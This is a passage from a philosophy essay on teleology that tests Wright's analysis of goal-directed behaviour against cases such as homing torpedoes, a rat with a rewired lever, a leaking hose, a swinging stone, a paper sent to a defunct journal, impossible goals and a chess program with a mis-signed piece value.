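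It seems more natural to say that the engineers aimed the second missile at the mast than that the missile was trying to get there. The 1943 essay on feedback treats guns similarly. The welded missile certainly has a function, and so does its flight. So the history reading alone may be a better account of functions than of goals. That would also help with Wright's plankton, whose movement follows the light but may exist because of the oxygen.

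People disagree more about the lightning missile. Koons discusses a similar case, a "swamp-bird" that forms spontaneously, without ancestors, and can fly. If functions depend on history, its wings do not have the function of enabling flight. Millikan and Fred Dretske, another philosopher who explains the mind through functions, accept this consequence. Koons would rather avoid it. He proposes that a feature has a function if something with the same internal organisation is more likely than not to have arisen through the right sort of history. Almost everything built like a bird has bird ancestors, so the swamp-bird's wings are for flying. A stone that happens to look like a crude arrowhead is different, because nature fairly often produces such stones by accident.

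On this proposal, the lightning missile presumably gets a goal from the factories that make missiles like it. But the proposal has an odd consequence for arrowheads. Suppose a valley contains a thousand stones of a certain crude shape, and people made 300 of them for their arrows while frost made the other 700. If these figures match the objective chances, a stone of this shape has a 30 per cent chance of having the right history. That is less than half, so the proposal implies that none of the stones is for tipping arrows, including the 300 that people made for that purpose.

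The present-sensitivity reading has its own difficulty, because "if different behaviour led to G" could refer to several kinds of change. If the ship moves, the torpedo adjusts. But suppose a mechanic has reversed the rudder linkage, so that the signal for port moves the rudder to starboard. The torpedo would now have to send the opposite signal to hit the ship, and it never does. A sailor steering by hand would notice the fault in a few seconds. The torpedo is sensitive to the ship's position but not to the effects of its own signals, and anyone who uses this reading has to decide whether that is enough to make its behaviour goal-directed.

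### The rat and the rewired lever

The rat that presses a lever for food is harder to classify than either missile. Its behaviour has the right history, since operant conditioning produced it. In 1976 Ringen gave limited support to Skinner's view that such behaviour is purposive. He also argued that Charles Taylor's analysis of goals clarifies how operant behaviour differs from respondent behaviour. A preceding stimulus sets off respondent behaviour, such as a dog's salivating when food touches its tongue.

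Porpora (1980), in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, replied that operant conditioning is a non-teleological form of explanation, and that Taylor's attack on older kinds of behaviourism therefore applies to Skinner as well. He argued that the principle of operant conditioning cannot predict the behaviour of higher animals economically. He also thought that it tacitly assumes a capacity for teleological behaviour, and that once we admit an animal has this capacity, we no longer need the principle.

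The rat example also shows how much can depend on the ambiguity Porpora found in Wright's analysis. Suppose the rat has pressed the lever five hundred times and received food each time. Overnight the experimenter disconnects the lever and attaches the food supply to a chain. The next morning the rat presses the lever. On the history reading, it does so in order to get food, because the food that followed earlier presses explains this one, even though a different action now leads to food and the rat does not perform it.

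If we come back after an hour, the rat may be pulling the chain. Its behaviour is then sensitive to what leads to food over an hour, but not over a minute. "Would now behave differently" therefore needs a time limit. If the limit is very long, natural selection would make even reflexes sensitive to their results, since a population might eventually blink less if blinking stopped protecting the eye. The rat fails the test if the limit is only a moment, though a person who had just read a notice about the chain would pass.

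In *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, Ringen treated this ambiguity as an advantage. That is fair as a point about ordinary usage, since people use "in order to" loosely. It is less helpful for deciding whether the rat's first press of the morning had a goal, because the answer is yes on one reading and no on the other.

Ringen later took a stricter view. In *Adaptation, teleology, and selection by consequences* (1993), he argued that natural selection and reinforcement are both selection processes, and that selection processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological. He reserved "teleological" for processes that involve a mind or a life-force. If he was right, selection and learning do not produce teleology, which leaves only design among the three histories that satisfy the history reading. The torpedo's goal would then come from the minds of its engineers, and a machine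 that learned its behaviour from rewards could not acquire a goal in that way.

### Whether the goal is a cause

On both readings, Wright's "because" is causal in a broad sense, but not everyone interprets him this way. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, distinguishes a causal interpretation of Wright's account from a non-causal one.

On the causal interpretation, a consequence can explain behaviour only if it is also a cause. This can happen in two ways. First, a past consequence may have helped to produce the present behaviour, as when earlier zebras survived because their stripes deterred biting flies. Garson, who defends a theory of this kind about functions, uses "teleological" to mean only that biologists often use statements about functions as causal explanations. Second, the cause and the consequence may form a circle. A living cell continues to exist because it maintains itself,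 and its continued existence makes further maintenance possible.

The circular version fits cells well but not torpedoes, since a torpedo that reaches its goal destroys itself. Nahas finds similar problems among animals. Salmon die from the effort of swimming upriver to spawn, and people smoke even though it harms them. Some defenders reply that an action can belong to a habit that keeps itself going. On that view, the goal of waving to a waiter would be to make it possible to wave again, when the goal is to get the waiter's attention.

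On the non-causal interpretation, a goal explains behaviour by showing why that behaviour was the thing to do, given the goal. Means depend systematically on goals, so if the goal changed and everything else stayed the same, the means would change too. For example, turning a thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 18 °C makes the heater run less. A torpedo has no such dial, so an engineer could change its goal only by rebuilding part of it, and something besides the goal would then have changed.

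Nahas finds support in Wright for both interpretations. In 1972 Wright wrote that the contrast between causal and teleological explanations lies "among etiologies, not between etiologies and something else". But in 1968 he had denied that anyone could translate teleological expressions into causal ones. These remarks are compatible if in 1968 he meant only that the two kinds of sentence differ in meaning. "The torpedo turned in order to hit the ship" does not mean the same as any sentence about engineers and circuits, but facts about engineers and circuits may still make it true. Since Wright also explained "because" as "is brought about by the fact that", he seems more likely to have intended the causal interpretation.

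A consequence can also explain something without being a goal or a cause. In many species there are about as many males as females, and R. A. Fisher explained why. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and each female has four young. The females have 320 young, so on average a male fathers 16 while a female bears four. A parent who produces sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the numbers are even. Elliott Sober called this an *equilibrium explanation*, because it shows that the population would have reached even numbers whatever ratio it started with. Nobody thinks the population is trying to have equal numbers of each sex. If consequences can explain in this way, a non-causal account of goals has to say what a goal adds. Nahas asks whether the account he prefers is really an equilibrium explanation.

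The philosopher T. L. Short has a different objection to the causal interpretation. He argues that consequence-etiology is mechanistic at bottom because it explains an adaptation by particular events, namely its past consequences, whereas a final cause is a *type* of outcome. If the torpedo's engineers ran forty trials, a list of what happened in each one, including which wire an engineer moved after the seventeenth, would be a mechanical history. From that list, it might look like a coincidence that so many of the changes led to hits. It stops looking like one once we add that the engineers selected the circuits *for* hitting ships. Short does not think that every explanation by types is teleological. The laws of heat explain why a hot drink cools no matter how its molecules move, but this explanation isn't teleological because nothing selects the drink for cooling.

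Short's complaint resembles the one in *Two Kinds of Teleological Explanation*. But it seems to apply more to Millikan's rewritten condition than to Wright's, which mentions what B *tends* to do rather than any past instances. Short's remark about selection is still valuable because it suggests why a cooling drink has no goal.

### Boorse's leaking hose

Boorse's best-known objections to Wright concern things that persist because of their effects but plainly don't exist for the sake of those effects. In a 1976 paper he imagined a scientist who builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. The scientist switches it on and notices a break in the hose, but he inhales the escaping gas and falls unconscious before he can repair it. The break releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas; otherwise the scientist would have mended it. On Wright's analysis,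 the function of the break is therefore to release gas.

The example is about a function, but we can turn it into one about behaviour. Leaking chlorine tends to knock out people nearby, and the hose keeps leaking because it has knocked out the scientist. Both of Wright's conditions seem to hold, but the hose is not leaking in order to knock him out. The reply that the leak began for some other reason, and that its effect explains only why it continued, would also count against explanations by natural selection, which explain why traits continue after they first appear by chance.

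In another of Boorse's cases, a man is too overweight to exercise and stays overweight because he does not exercise, but nobody would say that his weight is for preventing exercise. In a similar later example, a small rock props up a bigger one in a fast stream, and the water would wash the small rock away if it weren't holding up the big one. Koons adds the example of ice in the crevice of a rock. The ice keeps the crevice open and is there because the crevice is open.

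All these cases are a problem for the history reading if any past effect that helps to explain the present is enough. They are not a problem for the stricter version, which requires design, selection or learning, because nobody designed the break and it does not descend from earlier breaks that succeeded by releasing gas. Millikan's theory excludes the small rock for the same reason, since rocks do not produce copies of themselves. The cases are not a problem for the present-sensitivity reading either, because the hose would not have made a loud noise if the scientist had been wearing a gas mask and only a loud noise could have knocked him out.

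### The pendulum

A stone hangs from a vine. Whichever way the wind blows it, it swings back toward its lowest point, and after enough swings it hangs still. On the present-sensitivity reading, the stone seems to swing in order to come to rest.

The stone does not swing *because* swinging brings it to rest. Without friction and air resistance, it would swing back just the same and never come to rest. But the torpedo fails the same kind of test. When the mechanic reverses its rudder linkage, it keeps sending its signals even though they no longer lead to hits. The stone and the torpedo both adjust to a change in starting position, but neither adjusts to a change in what its behaviour leads to.

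Nahas quotes a contrast from William James that might help. If you hold a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings press against the card for ever, whereas Romeo will find a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet. Like the filings, the stone will lean against a plank that someone puts in its path. But a torpedo will also run into a net, so James's test separates Romeo from the stone but wrongly groups the torpedo with the stone.

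| Case | History reading | Present-sensitivity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | Has a goal | Has a goal |
| Missile made by lightning | No goal | Has a goal |
| Missile with welded fins | Has a goal | No goal |
| Leaking hose | Has a goal, unless the history must be one of design, selection or learning | No goal |
| Stone on a vine | No goal | Has a goal |
| Builder's plumb line | Has a goal | Has a goal |

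An obvious response is to require both. That would exclude the hose, the stone and the missile with welded fins, and keep the torpedo. It would also exclude the missile made by lightning, a result many people could accept. The plumb line, a weight on a string, is more of a problem. Builders hang it up because it comes to rest pointing straight down, so it has the right sort of history, and it responds to its starting position just as the stone does. On the combined reading, the weight swings in order to hang straight. This is less absurd than saying the same of a stone on a vine, but the weight seems to have a function rather than a goal.

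### Bedau's requirement of a benefit

Bedau uses pendulums against feedback theories rather than against Wright, but his argument bears on the present-sensitivity reading. He argues that even an extremely complicated pendulum has no goal, although Nagel's requirement of independent variables suggests that an ordinary pendulum lacks one merely because it is too simple. He first hangs the weight from a rubber band, which changes length with the temperature, then suspends a pendulum from a balloon, so that the pull of gravity varies with its height. He also puts a magnet underneath a steel weight, so that two independent forces pull it back. Finally, he combines all of these, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

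Bedau concludes that the pendulum lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a steam engine's governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a pendulum's return to rest need not be good for anyone. He tests the idea by keeping the mechanism the same and adding a beneficiary. Suppose a creature has an organ like a marble in a bowl, which gives it a sense of balance, or people put a marble in a bowl on a flat surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble rolls exactly as before, but now it belongs to a larger system that has a goal.

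In Bedau's sense, something can be good *for* a thing only if that thing has interests that don't depend on what anybody else cares about. A plant does better with water even if nobody wants it to. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so the water isn't good for it.

A torpedo has no interests either. Andrew Woodfield's similar condition excluded it for that reason, but Bedau allows the benefit to go to a user. The navy that fires the torpedo benefits from hits, or at least believes it does. If the crew fire at one of their own ships by mistake, the hit benefits none of them, but the torpedo still turns in order to hit the ship. Bedau could answer that such hits only have to be beneficial usually.

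The requirement works less well if we combine it with the present-sensitivity reading. Suppose a hiker falls asleep directly under the stone on the vine and would get a nasty bump if it kept swinging. The stone's coming to rest is now good for someone, so while the hiker is asleep, the stone would then be swinging in order to come to rest, and it would lose this goal when the hiker leaves.

Bedau has a way to exclude the stone whose swinging benefits a hiker. As Koons explains, Bedau distinguishes three "grades" of involvement for value. In the lowest grade, B brings about G and G is good. The middle grade adds Wright's requirement that B occur because it brings about G. In the highest grade, the goodness of G also helps explain why B occurs. The stone fails the highest grade because the hiker's benefit plays no part in why it swings. The torpedo passes, since engineers gave it its circuit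 because hits were good for the navy. But then it passes mainly because of its history, and a plumb line also passes, because builders hang it up for the sake of a benefit.

Koons describes a case from Alvin Plantinga that supports such a requirement. A brutal regime introduces a gene that makes people in a hated minority nearly blind, and kills those who lack it. The gene is then common because it damages sight, but it seems wrong to say that damaging sight is its function. Weapons cast some doubt on this judgment, since a landmine is there because it injures people, and that is undoubtedly its function. Perhaps the gene seems different because we think of it as part of its victims rather than as a tool of the regime.

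### Looking forward instead of back

In "Functions and Goal Directedness" (1992), Berent Enç and Fred Adams compared etiological accounts of function with *forward-looking* ones, which are based on what a thing is now disposed to do. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter had proposed a forward-looking account in 1987. On their view, as Koons summarises it, a trait has a function if what it tends to do improves the animal's chances of reproducing here and now.

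Requiring that the behaviour improve the chances of reproducing excludes the stone on a vine, because a stone can't reproduce. A torpedo can't either, but one could say that navies order more of the models that hit ships, so turning towards noise improves a model's prospects of being copied, which is something like reproductive fitness. But a model might also win orders because it turns gracefully in demonstrations for admirals, and impressing admirals is not the torpedo's goal when it turns at sea.

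Koons objects more generally that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so we can't tell what would count as a copy of a thing unless it already belongs to a family of similar things. That makes the account less forward-looking than it first appears. It does not help with the missile made by lightning, which has no such family unless we include the factory-made missiles.

### Koons on how a tendency can be a cause

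Koons tries to say precisely how one causal connection, from turning to hits, can help to cause something else, the turning. An obvious way to express this *higher-order causation* uses probabilities:

Pr(B, given that B raises the chance of G) > Pr(B, given that B does not raise the chance of G)

This means the torpedo is more likely to turn towards noise if such turns raise the chance of a hit than if they don't. But as things are, turning either raises that chance or it doesn't. There is no 40 per cent probability, say, that it does, so nothing in the present world corresponds to the case in which turning doesn't raise the chance of a hit.

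Christopher Hitchcock suggested in 1996 that we compare different populations, some of them imaginary. Suppose there are a hundred navies, and turning towards noise leads to hits in the waters of fifty of them. Of these fifty, 48 build torpedoes that turn towards noise, compared with only one of the other fifty. Whether turning towards noise leads to hits clearly makes a difference to whether navies build such torpedoes. Koons replies that we need a principled way to choose and weight the imaginary navies, and that we could find it only if we already knew the chances that the comparison was meant to define.

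His own proposal is to take the part of the world that caused B and remove from it the fact that B tends to lead to G. If what remains would still have been enough to cause B, the tendency was not part of the cause. This is true of the stone on the vine, because its position, its weight and the vine make it swing back whether or not swinging leads to rest.

The result for the torpedo again depends on whether we count the engineers' work. If we consider only the last second, the tendency is unnecessary, as it was for the stone, but if we include the engineers' trials, it is indispensable. So Koons's test appears to favour the history reading for torpedoes, although he wants a definition that does not depend on a thing's actual past.

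The test alone would not exclude the ice in the crevice, so Koons adds two requirements. The functions of a thing's parts must mostly support one another, and things of that kind must exist partly because of this mutual support. A function fits into the system if fulfilling it makes many of the others more likely to succeed and does not make most of them much less likely to. A torpedo's microphones help its rudder, and its rudder helps its explosive. The explosive destroys the other parts, but only after they have fulfilled their functions. Ice in a crevice has no comparable set of mutually supporting functions.

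This seems a good account of what distinguishes an organism or an artefact from a patch of ice. It is worse at identifying goals, since the missile with welded fins satisfies it as easily as the torpedo does. The missile's casing, fuel and fins support one another, and the missile exists because of that support. Koons set out to define functions rather than goals, and the missile has a function.

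### McShea's fields

McShea agrees with Wright that torpedoes can be goal-directed but looks outside the machine for the explanation. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea 2021) sets out his *field theory*. A field here is any physical structure that is larger than a thing and surrounds it. Some fields can guide what is inside them, as the noise around a ship can bring a straying torpedo back on course. Colliding billiard balls also affect each other's movements, but neither surrounds the other, and a ball knocked off course does not return to it.

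Babcock and McShea distinguish guidance from mechanism. A young sunflower has internal machinery for turning to follow the sun, but this machinery does not contain the information about where the sun is. Sunflowers kept in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp stop following the daily path from east to west. Similarly, the torpedo's circuits are essential to homing but do not by themselves determine where it should go. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock 2024) gives the example of a dung beetle that rolls its ball away from the pile in a straight line at night. The Milky Way is the field that guides the beetle, and its nerves allow it to correct its course.

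The stone on the vine seems to count as well. The Earth's gravity surrounds the stone, acts on it wherever it swings, and brings it back from either side. Babcock and McShea might not regard this as a refutation, because they do not offer necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. They describe a pattern they find in many systems. McShea and Babcock also question the assumption that teleology is all or nothing, so they could treat the stone as a very slight case of it. But someone who wanted to know why the torpedo has a goal and the stone has none would still need an answer.

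Another problem is that the same field can guide two things towards different goals. Suppose two torpedoes are in the water near the same ship, and a technician has swapped the wires from the two microphones in one of them, so that it turns away from noise instead of towards it. It does this in any current and from any starting point, and always ends in the quietest water it can reach. The same sound surrounds and guides both torpedoes, so only the wiring explains why one approaches the ship and the other avoids it.

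Babcock and McShea can say that the wiring is part of the mechanism and the guidance comes from the sound. This explains how each torpedo stays on course, but not why one heads towards the ship and the other away from it. We also can't tell from the sound whether the second torpedo is a botched weapon or a decoy built to escape. We would have to ask the technician whether he swapped the wires by mistake.

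## Misguided but goal-directed: the paper sent to a defunct journal

A historian finishes a paper on medieval bridges and decides to send it to a journal she remembers from her student days. She finds the submission page, converts her file to the right format, uploads it and receives an automatic thank-you message. But the journal closed two years ago and its publisher forgot to take down the page, so nobody will read her paper.

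She uploaded the paper in order to get it published. She would say so herself, and someone who knew about the closure would feel sorry for her but give the same explanation. Yet uploading papers to a closed journal does not tend to get them published. We can state the puzzle as an argument:

1. The historian submitted her paper to this journal in order to get it published.
2. Submitting the paper to this journal did not tend to bring about its publication.
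3. So behaviour can be directed at a goal that it does not tend to bring about.

If both premises are true, Wright's tendency condition is not necessary for goal-directedness. His because condition fails too, since nothing can happen because of a tendency that does not exist. A council could close a steady footbridge because it believed the bridge swayed, but not because the bridge swayed.

The torpedo that ran out of fuel short of the ship was less of a problem for Wright's account, because turning towards noise leads to hits often enough, even though it failed that time. But every submission to the defunct journal will fail, however good the paper.

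It is hard to deny the first premise by saying that the historian's goal was only to submit the paper, which she did. Suppose a colleague uploads a paper on the same morning, with the same hopes, to a journal that is still running. If his goal was publication and hers was only submission, their goals differed because of a fact that neither of them knew and that did not affect what either of them did. The more promising replies therefore reject the second premise or change Wright's conditions.

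### Blocked means, useless means, long shots and impossible goals

Behaviour can fail to bring about its goal for several reasons, and a reply that deals with one kind of failure may not help with another.

*Blocked means* are means that would have worked if nothing had got in the way. For example, the colleague may use a good method to submit his paper, but the journal loses it because of a server fault that afternoon.

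Other means never work for anyone. *Goal orientation*, an entry on the website Frozen Evolution, compares treating a sore throat with antibiotics and treating it with an incantation. Both treatments are goal-oriented, although an incantation is useless. (Antibiotics do nothing for most sore throats either, because viruses cause most of them, so many patients who take them are in much the same position as the person chanting.)

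Suppose a famous journal publishes 1 in 200 of the papers it receives. Submitting a paper there is a *long shot*, but it does raise the paper's chance of being published there from zero. Long shots like this are therefore no more of a problem for Wright's account than torpedoes that usually miss.

Impossible goals are a greater threat. Tugby discusses Ehring's example of Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Ehring later devoted an article to the topic, *Teleology and impossible goals* (1986). A mathematician trying to prove a false conjecture is an even harder case than Smith, since the laws of physics could perhaps have been different, but the conjecture could not have had a proof.

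Weakening the tendency condition, so that behaviour only has to bring the agent *closer* to the goal, would deal with only some of these cases. Cíntora (2006), in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, argues that it can be rational to pursue a valuable but impossible goal if one can approach it without any known limit. His question is whether such goals are rational, but the weaker condition would suit the same cases. A pianist who practises in order to play flawlessly may never do so, but practice reduces the number of wrong notes. Smith also meets the condition if he only wants to go slightly faster than light, since his engines can take him from 90 to 99 per cent of its speed. If he wants to go twice as fast as light, he will never get even halfway. The mathematician gets no closer to a proof, because no proof exists.

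The historian's case lies somewhere between blocked and useless means. Publication is possible, but to revive the journal someone would have to hire editors and find readers, which is more like founding a new journal than restarting a server. However, submitting papers there did work for decades, whereas using an incantation to cure a sore throat has never worked.

### Nissen's objections

Lowell Nissen used impossible goals to argue against Wright in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (1983). He called Wright's analysis "ingenious and insightful" but thought it contained four errors.

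The most basic objection is that intentional human action does not have a consequence-etiology. People's behaviour may in fact tend to have a certain result, but that tendency is not why they act. If this objection is right, then contrary to what Wright claimed, the consequence-etiology cannot be what we carry over when we extend "in order to" from people to torpedoes.

The two historians illustrate why someone might think this. They had the same hopes and beliefs, and they did the same things. Her belief that submitting would help was enough to make her upload the paper, since submitting it had no real tendency to get it published. The same sort of belief was presumably enough in his case too, so explaining why he submitted his paper doesn't seem to require the fact that submitting it really did tend to get it published.

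Wright could answer that the colleague's belief also has an explanation. Journals do publish papers, and the colleague learned this by reading them. Their tendency to publish papers therefore explains his belief, which explains his upload. This seems right about the colleague. We could say something similar about the historian, who formed her belief when the journal was running, but then she uploads her paper because submissions used to lead to publication.

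Nissen also objected that Wright had not solved the problem of reverse causation for the behaviour of animals and machines. Wright could usually reply that the tendency to produce a hit exists before any hit. That reply does not work for a particular chase that cannot succeed, because there is no future hit and, it seems, no present tendency to produce one.

Nissen's third complaint was that Wright assumed, despite contrary evidence, that the reference to purpose drops out when we extend our talk about people to other things. If the reference remains, then "the torpedo turned in order to hit the ship" still implicitly refers to someone's purpose, as Richard Taylor had suspected in 1950.

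His last objection was that Wright cannot account for *unrequired* behaviour directed at an impossible goal. He presumably included the word "unrequired" to block an escape. Smith cannot exceed the speed of light, but he would have to fire his engines to do it, so a defender could use Charles Taylor's term and say that the goal at least requires firing them. But suppose Smith also polishes the hull because he thinks a smooth ship moves through space more easily. He polishes it in order to exceed the speed of light, even though polishing is not required for that goal and does not tend to bring it about.

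### Choosing the type

A machine can also pursue a target it cannot reach. Suppose a heat-seeking missile that flies at 700 metres per second is launched 2 kilometres behind an aircraft flying directly away at 900 metres per second. The gap grows by 200 metres every second, so after ten seconds it is 4 kilometres. The missile still steers back whenever a gust pushes it off course, until its fuel runs out. We would ordinarily say that it was steering in order to reach the aircraft.

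Wright's defenders can point out that the tendency condition is about types of behaviour. The historian's upload is hopeless as a submission to *this* journal, but promising as a submission to *a* journal. Here are some invented figures:

| What the historian did, described as | Papers submitted | Papers published |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a paper to a journal this year | 1,000 | 200 (1 in 5) |
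| Submitting a paper to this journal at any time | 510 | 100 (about 1 in 5) |
| Submitting a paper to this journal since it closed | 10 | 0 |

All three descriptions are true of her upload, but it tends to lead to publication only under the first two. As with the torpedo's jammed rudder, the answer depends on the description, and Wright's formula does not specify which one to use. Any failure looks hopeless from the start if it is described narrowly enough, including the turns of a torpedo that is about to run out of fuel. A wide enough description makes almost anything look promising. For example, absent-mindedly sending a paper to a bakery is a case of *sending a paper to an organisation*, which quite often leads to publication.

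We can group the historian's submission with all those she could not have told apart from it at the time. These are submissions to journals with a working page, clear instructions and an automatic message of thanks. Nearly all such journals are open, so the type has a success rate of about 1 in 5. This is better than using the description she had in mind, because she had two in mind. She thought of herself as submitting to a journal and also as submitting to this one.

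The same rule works for the missile. It steers by the direction of the heat and cannot measure how fast the source is flying. Chases of fast and slow aircraft therefore belong to the same type, and if 3 in 10 of these chases end in a hit, the type tends to produce hits. The because condition can then also hold, since engineers chose this way of steering because of that tendency.

This answer works well for the missile and fairly well for the historian, but less well for useless means. The type would include every incantation that the believer could not tell apart from the one he is using, and none of them has any effect on a sore throat. We could widen the type to *following his grandmother's advice about illness*, much of which may be sound, but then we would again be choosing descriptions by the answers they produce.

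### A tendency that something blocks

A second defence considers only the single upload and holds that it did tend to lead to publication, but that the journal's closure prevented publication. The philosophical debate about dispositions gives this some support. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined an electric wire connected to a device that cuts off the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, although no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Like the uranium with boron rods in it, the wire has a disposition that the usual test would not reveal.

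Tugby finds a similar structure in one of Nissen's earlier examples, in which someone intends to lift a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle and be unable to continue. The injury does not show that the person had some other goal. David Lewis tried to deal with cases like Martin's by asking what the thing would do if it kept the relevant internal property for long enough. Similarly, we might ask what the weightlifter would do if the muscle stayed uninjured.

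This works well for the colleague whose paper disappears in a server fault. His submission was of a sort that leads to publication, and the fault interfered. It is less convincing for the closed journal, because whether an upload tends to lead to publication depends largely on people other than the author. If someone changes the lock on the only door a key fits, the key no longer tends to open anything, although the key itself hasn't changed. Closing the journal seems more like changing the lock than jamming it, since it removes the tendency instead of just blocking the result.

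A defender might say that the submission would have had a chance if the journal had been open. That is true, but so are other "would" statements. If a blackmailer had taken over the page, uploading the paper might have led to a demand for money, and nobody thinks that this was her goal. We ignore the blackmailer and imagine an open journal because we already know that she wanted to be published. Tugby raises this as a general problem for theories that rely on such statements. He suspects that the goal determines which statements matter, not the other way round, and thinks that if so, the theories have not explained goals in other terms.

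He illustrates this with another of Scheffler's animals, a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog seems to want to get out, but if it is freezing outside, the dog might stay when the door opens, much as the cat would have left its mouse for salmon. We could add "provided that its goal did not change" to the definition of a goal, but then the definition would include the word "goal".

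His own proposal treats goal-directedness as a real power of the person, animal or machine, one that explains such statements instead of depending on them. A power is a power to do something, even if its bearer never does it. He draws on the philosopher N. Kroll's theory that a disposition is a state directed at an end. When something activates the disposition, either the end comes about immediately or a process directed at it begins, and that process can fail. A missile in storage has its goal only in latent form, and the goal becomes active when someone launches the missile.

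Tugby distinguishes types from tokens to explain how a power can be directed at an event that never occurs. A cube of salt that stays dry for ever has the power to dissolve, but there is no particular dissolving for the power to be directed at. The power is directed at dissolving as a type, which he thinks exists even if nothing ever dissolves. On this view, the historian's power is directed at publication as a type, even though this paper is never published.

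Tugby's proposal gives a natural account of the missile: it has the power to hit aircraft, but this aircraft is too fast for the power to succeed. Would it still have that power if all aircraft became faster? David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have suggested that something has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. If those cases are targets at ten possible speeds, from 100 to 1,000 metres per second in steps of 100, the missile could catch the six slowest from behind with enough fuel, so it would succeed in 60 per cent of cases. But if the relevant cases are only the aircraft that now exist, and all of them fly at 900 metres per second, it would succeed in none. Whether the missile has the power therefore depends on which cases we count, as it did with the submissions.

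Impossible goals are harder for Tugby, since many philosophers deny that anything could have a power to do the impossible. Barbara Vetter ties powers closely to what is possible, but Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan accept some dispositions that nothing could ever bring out. A car might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, though no such surface could exist. Tugby thinks types can exist even when the laws of physics rule out any instance of them. If so, Smith's behaviour could be directed at the type *travelling faster than light*. Tugby is less hopeful about the goal of proving a false conjecture. He considers saying that deliberate action has its own special kind of direction, which would allow for such cases but would mean giving up a single theory of goals.

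Treating directedness at an end as a basic feature of powers also creates a problem for anyone who wants to defend Wright. He explains what it is to have a goal by the relation between behaviour and its results. If directedness is basic instead, his tendency and "because" conditions are at best evidence that a goal is there.

### Past success

When the historian submitted her paper, submitting to this journal no longer tended to lead to publication, though it once had. One could reply that past success is enough to make her behaviour goal-directed. She submitted because earlier submissions had led to publication, and she knew about them from reading the journal. This reply keeps the history reading of the because condition but drops the requirement that the behaviour still have the same tendency. Wright rejected a similar change to his formula, but someone else could accept it.

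This reply covers the missile if its manufacturer kept the design because earlier missiles had hit slower aircraft. It also explains why behaviour often continues for a while after it has stopped working, as when people keep dialling an old number or walking to a shop's old address.

But some misguided behaviour has never worked. If the historian had found the website of a journal that a swindler had made up, she would have submitted her paper for the same reason, but no submission to it would ever have led to publication. We could point to successful submissions to other journals, but then we would have to decide which are similar enough to count.

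Incantations are an odd case because they seem to work. Most sore throats clear up within a week, so recovery follows nearly every incantation, and this may well be why people keep using them. But recovering after an incantation is not the same as recovering because of it. Past events that only looked like successes explain the behaviour here, whereas Smith has no past successes, real or apparent.

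A newly designed missile also has no past successes. On its first flight it may chase an aircraft that it cannot catch, and we would describe that chase like any other. The history reading covers this flight only because it includes design. The engineers made the missile turn towards heat in order to produce hits. But suppose they made an arithmetic mistake, and the missile is too slow to catch any aircraft from any direction. Its turns still have the right kind of design behind them, but the engineers' false belief that the missile could hit aircraft explains that design.

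### What the agent believes or registers

The simplest way to count the historian's behaviour as goal-directed is to stop requiring that it really tend to bring about its goal. Wright did something like this for functions when he allowed that a faulty washer switch could have the function of working the washer because someone had put it there to do so. For behaviour, we would say that the historian wanted her paper published and uploaded it because she *believed* that would help.

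Woodfield gave an account of this sort in his 1976 book *Teleology*. In the central cases, someone does B for the sake of G because they want G and believe that B will contribute to it. This covers the closed journal, the incantation, and both Smith's polishing and his engines. It even covers the mathematician, because people can believe they are getting closer to proofs that do not exist.

But missiles do not have beliefs. As Tugby notes, Woodfield thought that talk of what a simple machine represents is a metaphor or analogy taken from minds. Tugby adds that belief may not help someone who wants to explain goals in other terms. Beliefs suit these cases because they can be about things that do not exist, but it is far from clear that we can explain how this is possible without mentioning goals.

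Tugby's baby son is a case between the historian and the missile. Tugby supposes that on some nights the baby cried and his parents slept through it. Crying does not tend to bring milk when everyone who could bring it is sound asleep, yet the baby may have been crying for milk. Or he may have wanted to play or be cuddled, and nothing happened afterwards to show which. A young baby presumably has no opinion about whether crying leads to milk. If his crying had a goal, then either having goals does not require belief or we need a much thinner notion of belief.

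In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976), Bennett proposed a weaker notion than belief, which he called *registration*. Roughly, an animal registers that something is so if its surroundings are like others in which that thing is conspicuously so, and the differences do not affect the animal. A frog that snaps at a small dark pellet registers that there is a fly, even if it has no beliefs about flies.

We could then rewrite Wright's two conditions:

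(i) in the circumstances that S registers, B would tend to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because B would tend to bring about G in those circumstances.

A fast aircraft affects the missile's steering in the same way as a slow one, so the missile registers an aircraft that it could catch. Steering towards such an aircraft would tend to produce a hit, and that is why the missile steers as it does, at least if we count the engineers' work. This account is close to the earlier proposal to group together the chases that the missile cannot tell apart. It also has the weakness that decoys revealed, since a flare would affect the steering in the same way too.

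Bennett reserved belief for creatures that can learn from their mistakes and look for relevant information, so registering something is not enough for believing it. When the historian hears that the journal has closed, she can send her paper somewhere else, and next time she will probably check the date of the latest issue. The missile, or another of the same model, would chase the next fast aircraft in the same way. So the fourth reply can cover the missile without attributing beliefs to it, as long as the missile's mistake is about its surroundings.

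Mistakes about cause and effect are a less clear case. The person who recites an incantation correctly registers the sore throat and is wrong only about what would cure it. A machine could make a similar mistake only if something inside it represented the effects of its own actions.

Suppose a chess program works out possible sequences of moves and adds up the value of the pieces each would leave on the board. A programmer mistakenly enters the value of the program's own queen with a minus sign, so the program gives away its queen at the first opportunity and loses every game. One natural description is that it gives away its queen *in order to win* but has the wrong idea about how to win. If someone corrects the sign, it stops doing this. The stored number thus plays part of the role that a false belief plays in a person.

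But someone else might say that the program's goal is to reach the highest total, and that giving away the queen is an excellent way to do that. On this description, it makes no mistake. The programmer wanted it to win, but that alone does not make winning the program's own goal. If the program could also detect that it had lost and changed its stored values as a result, we could say that the total was a bad means to winning.

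### Markers, error and giving up

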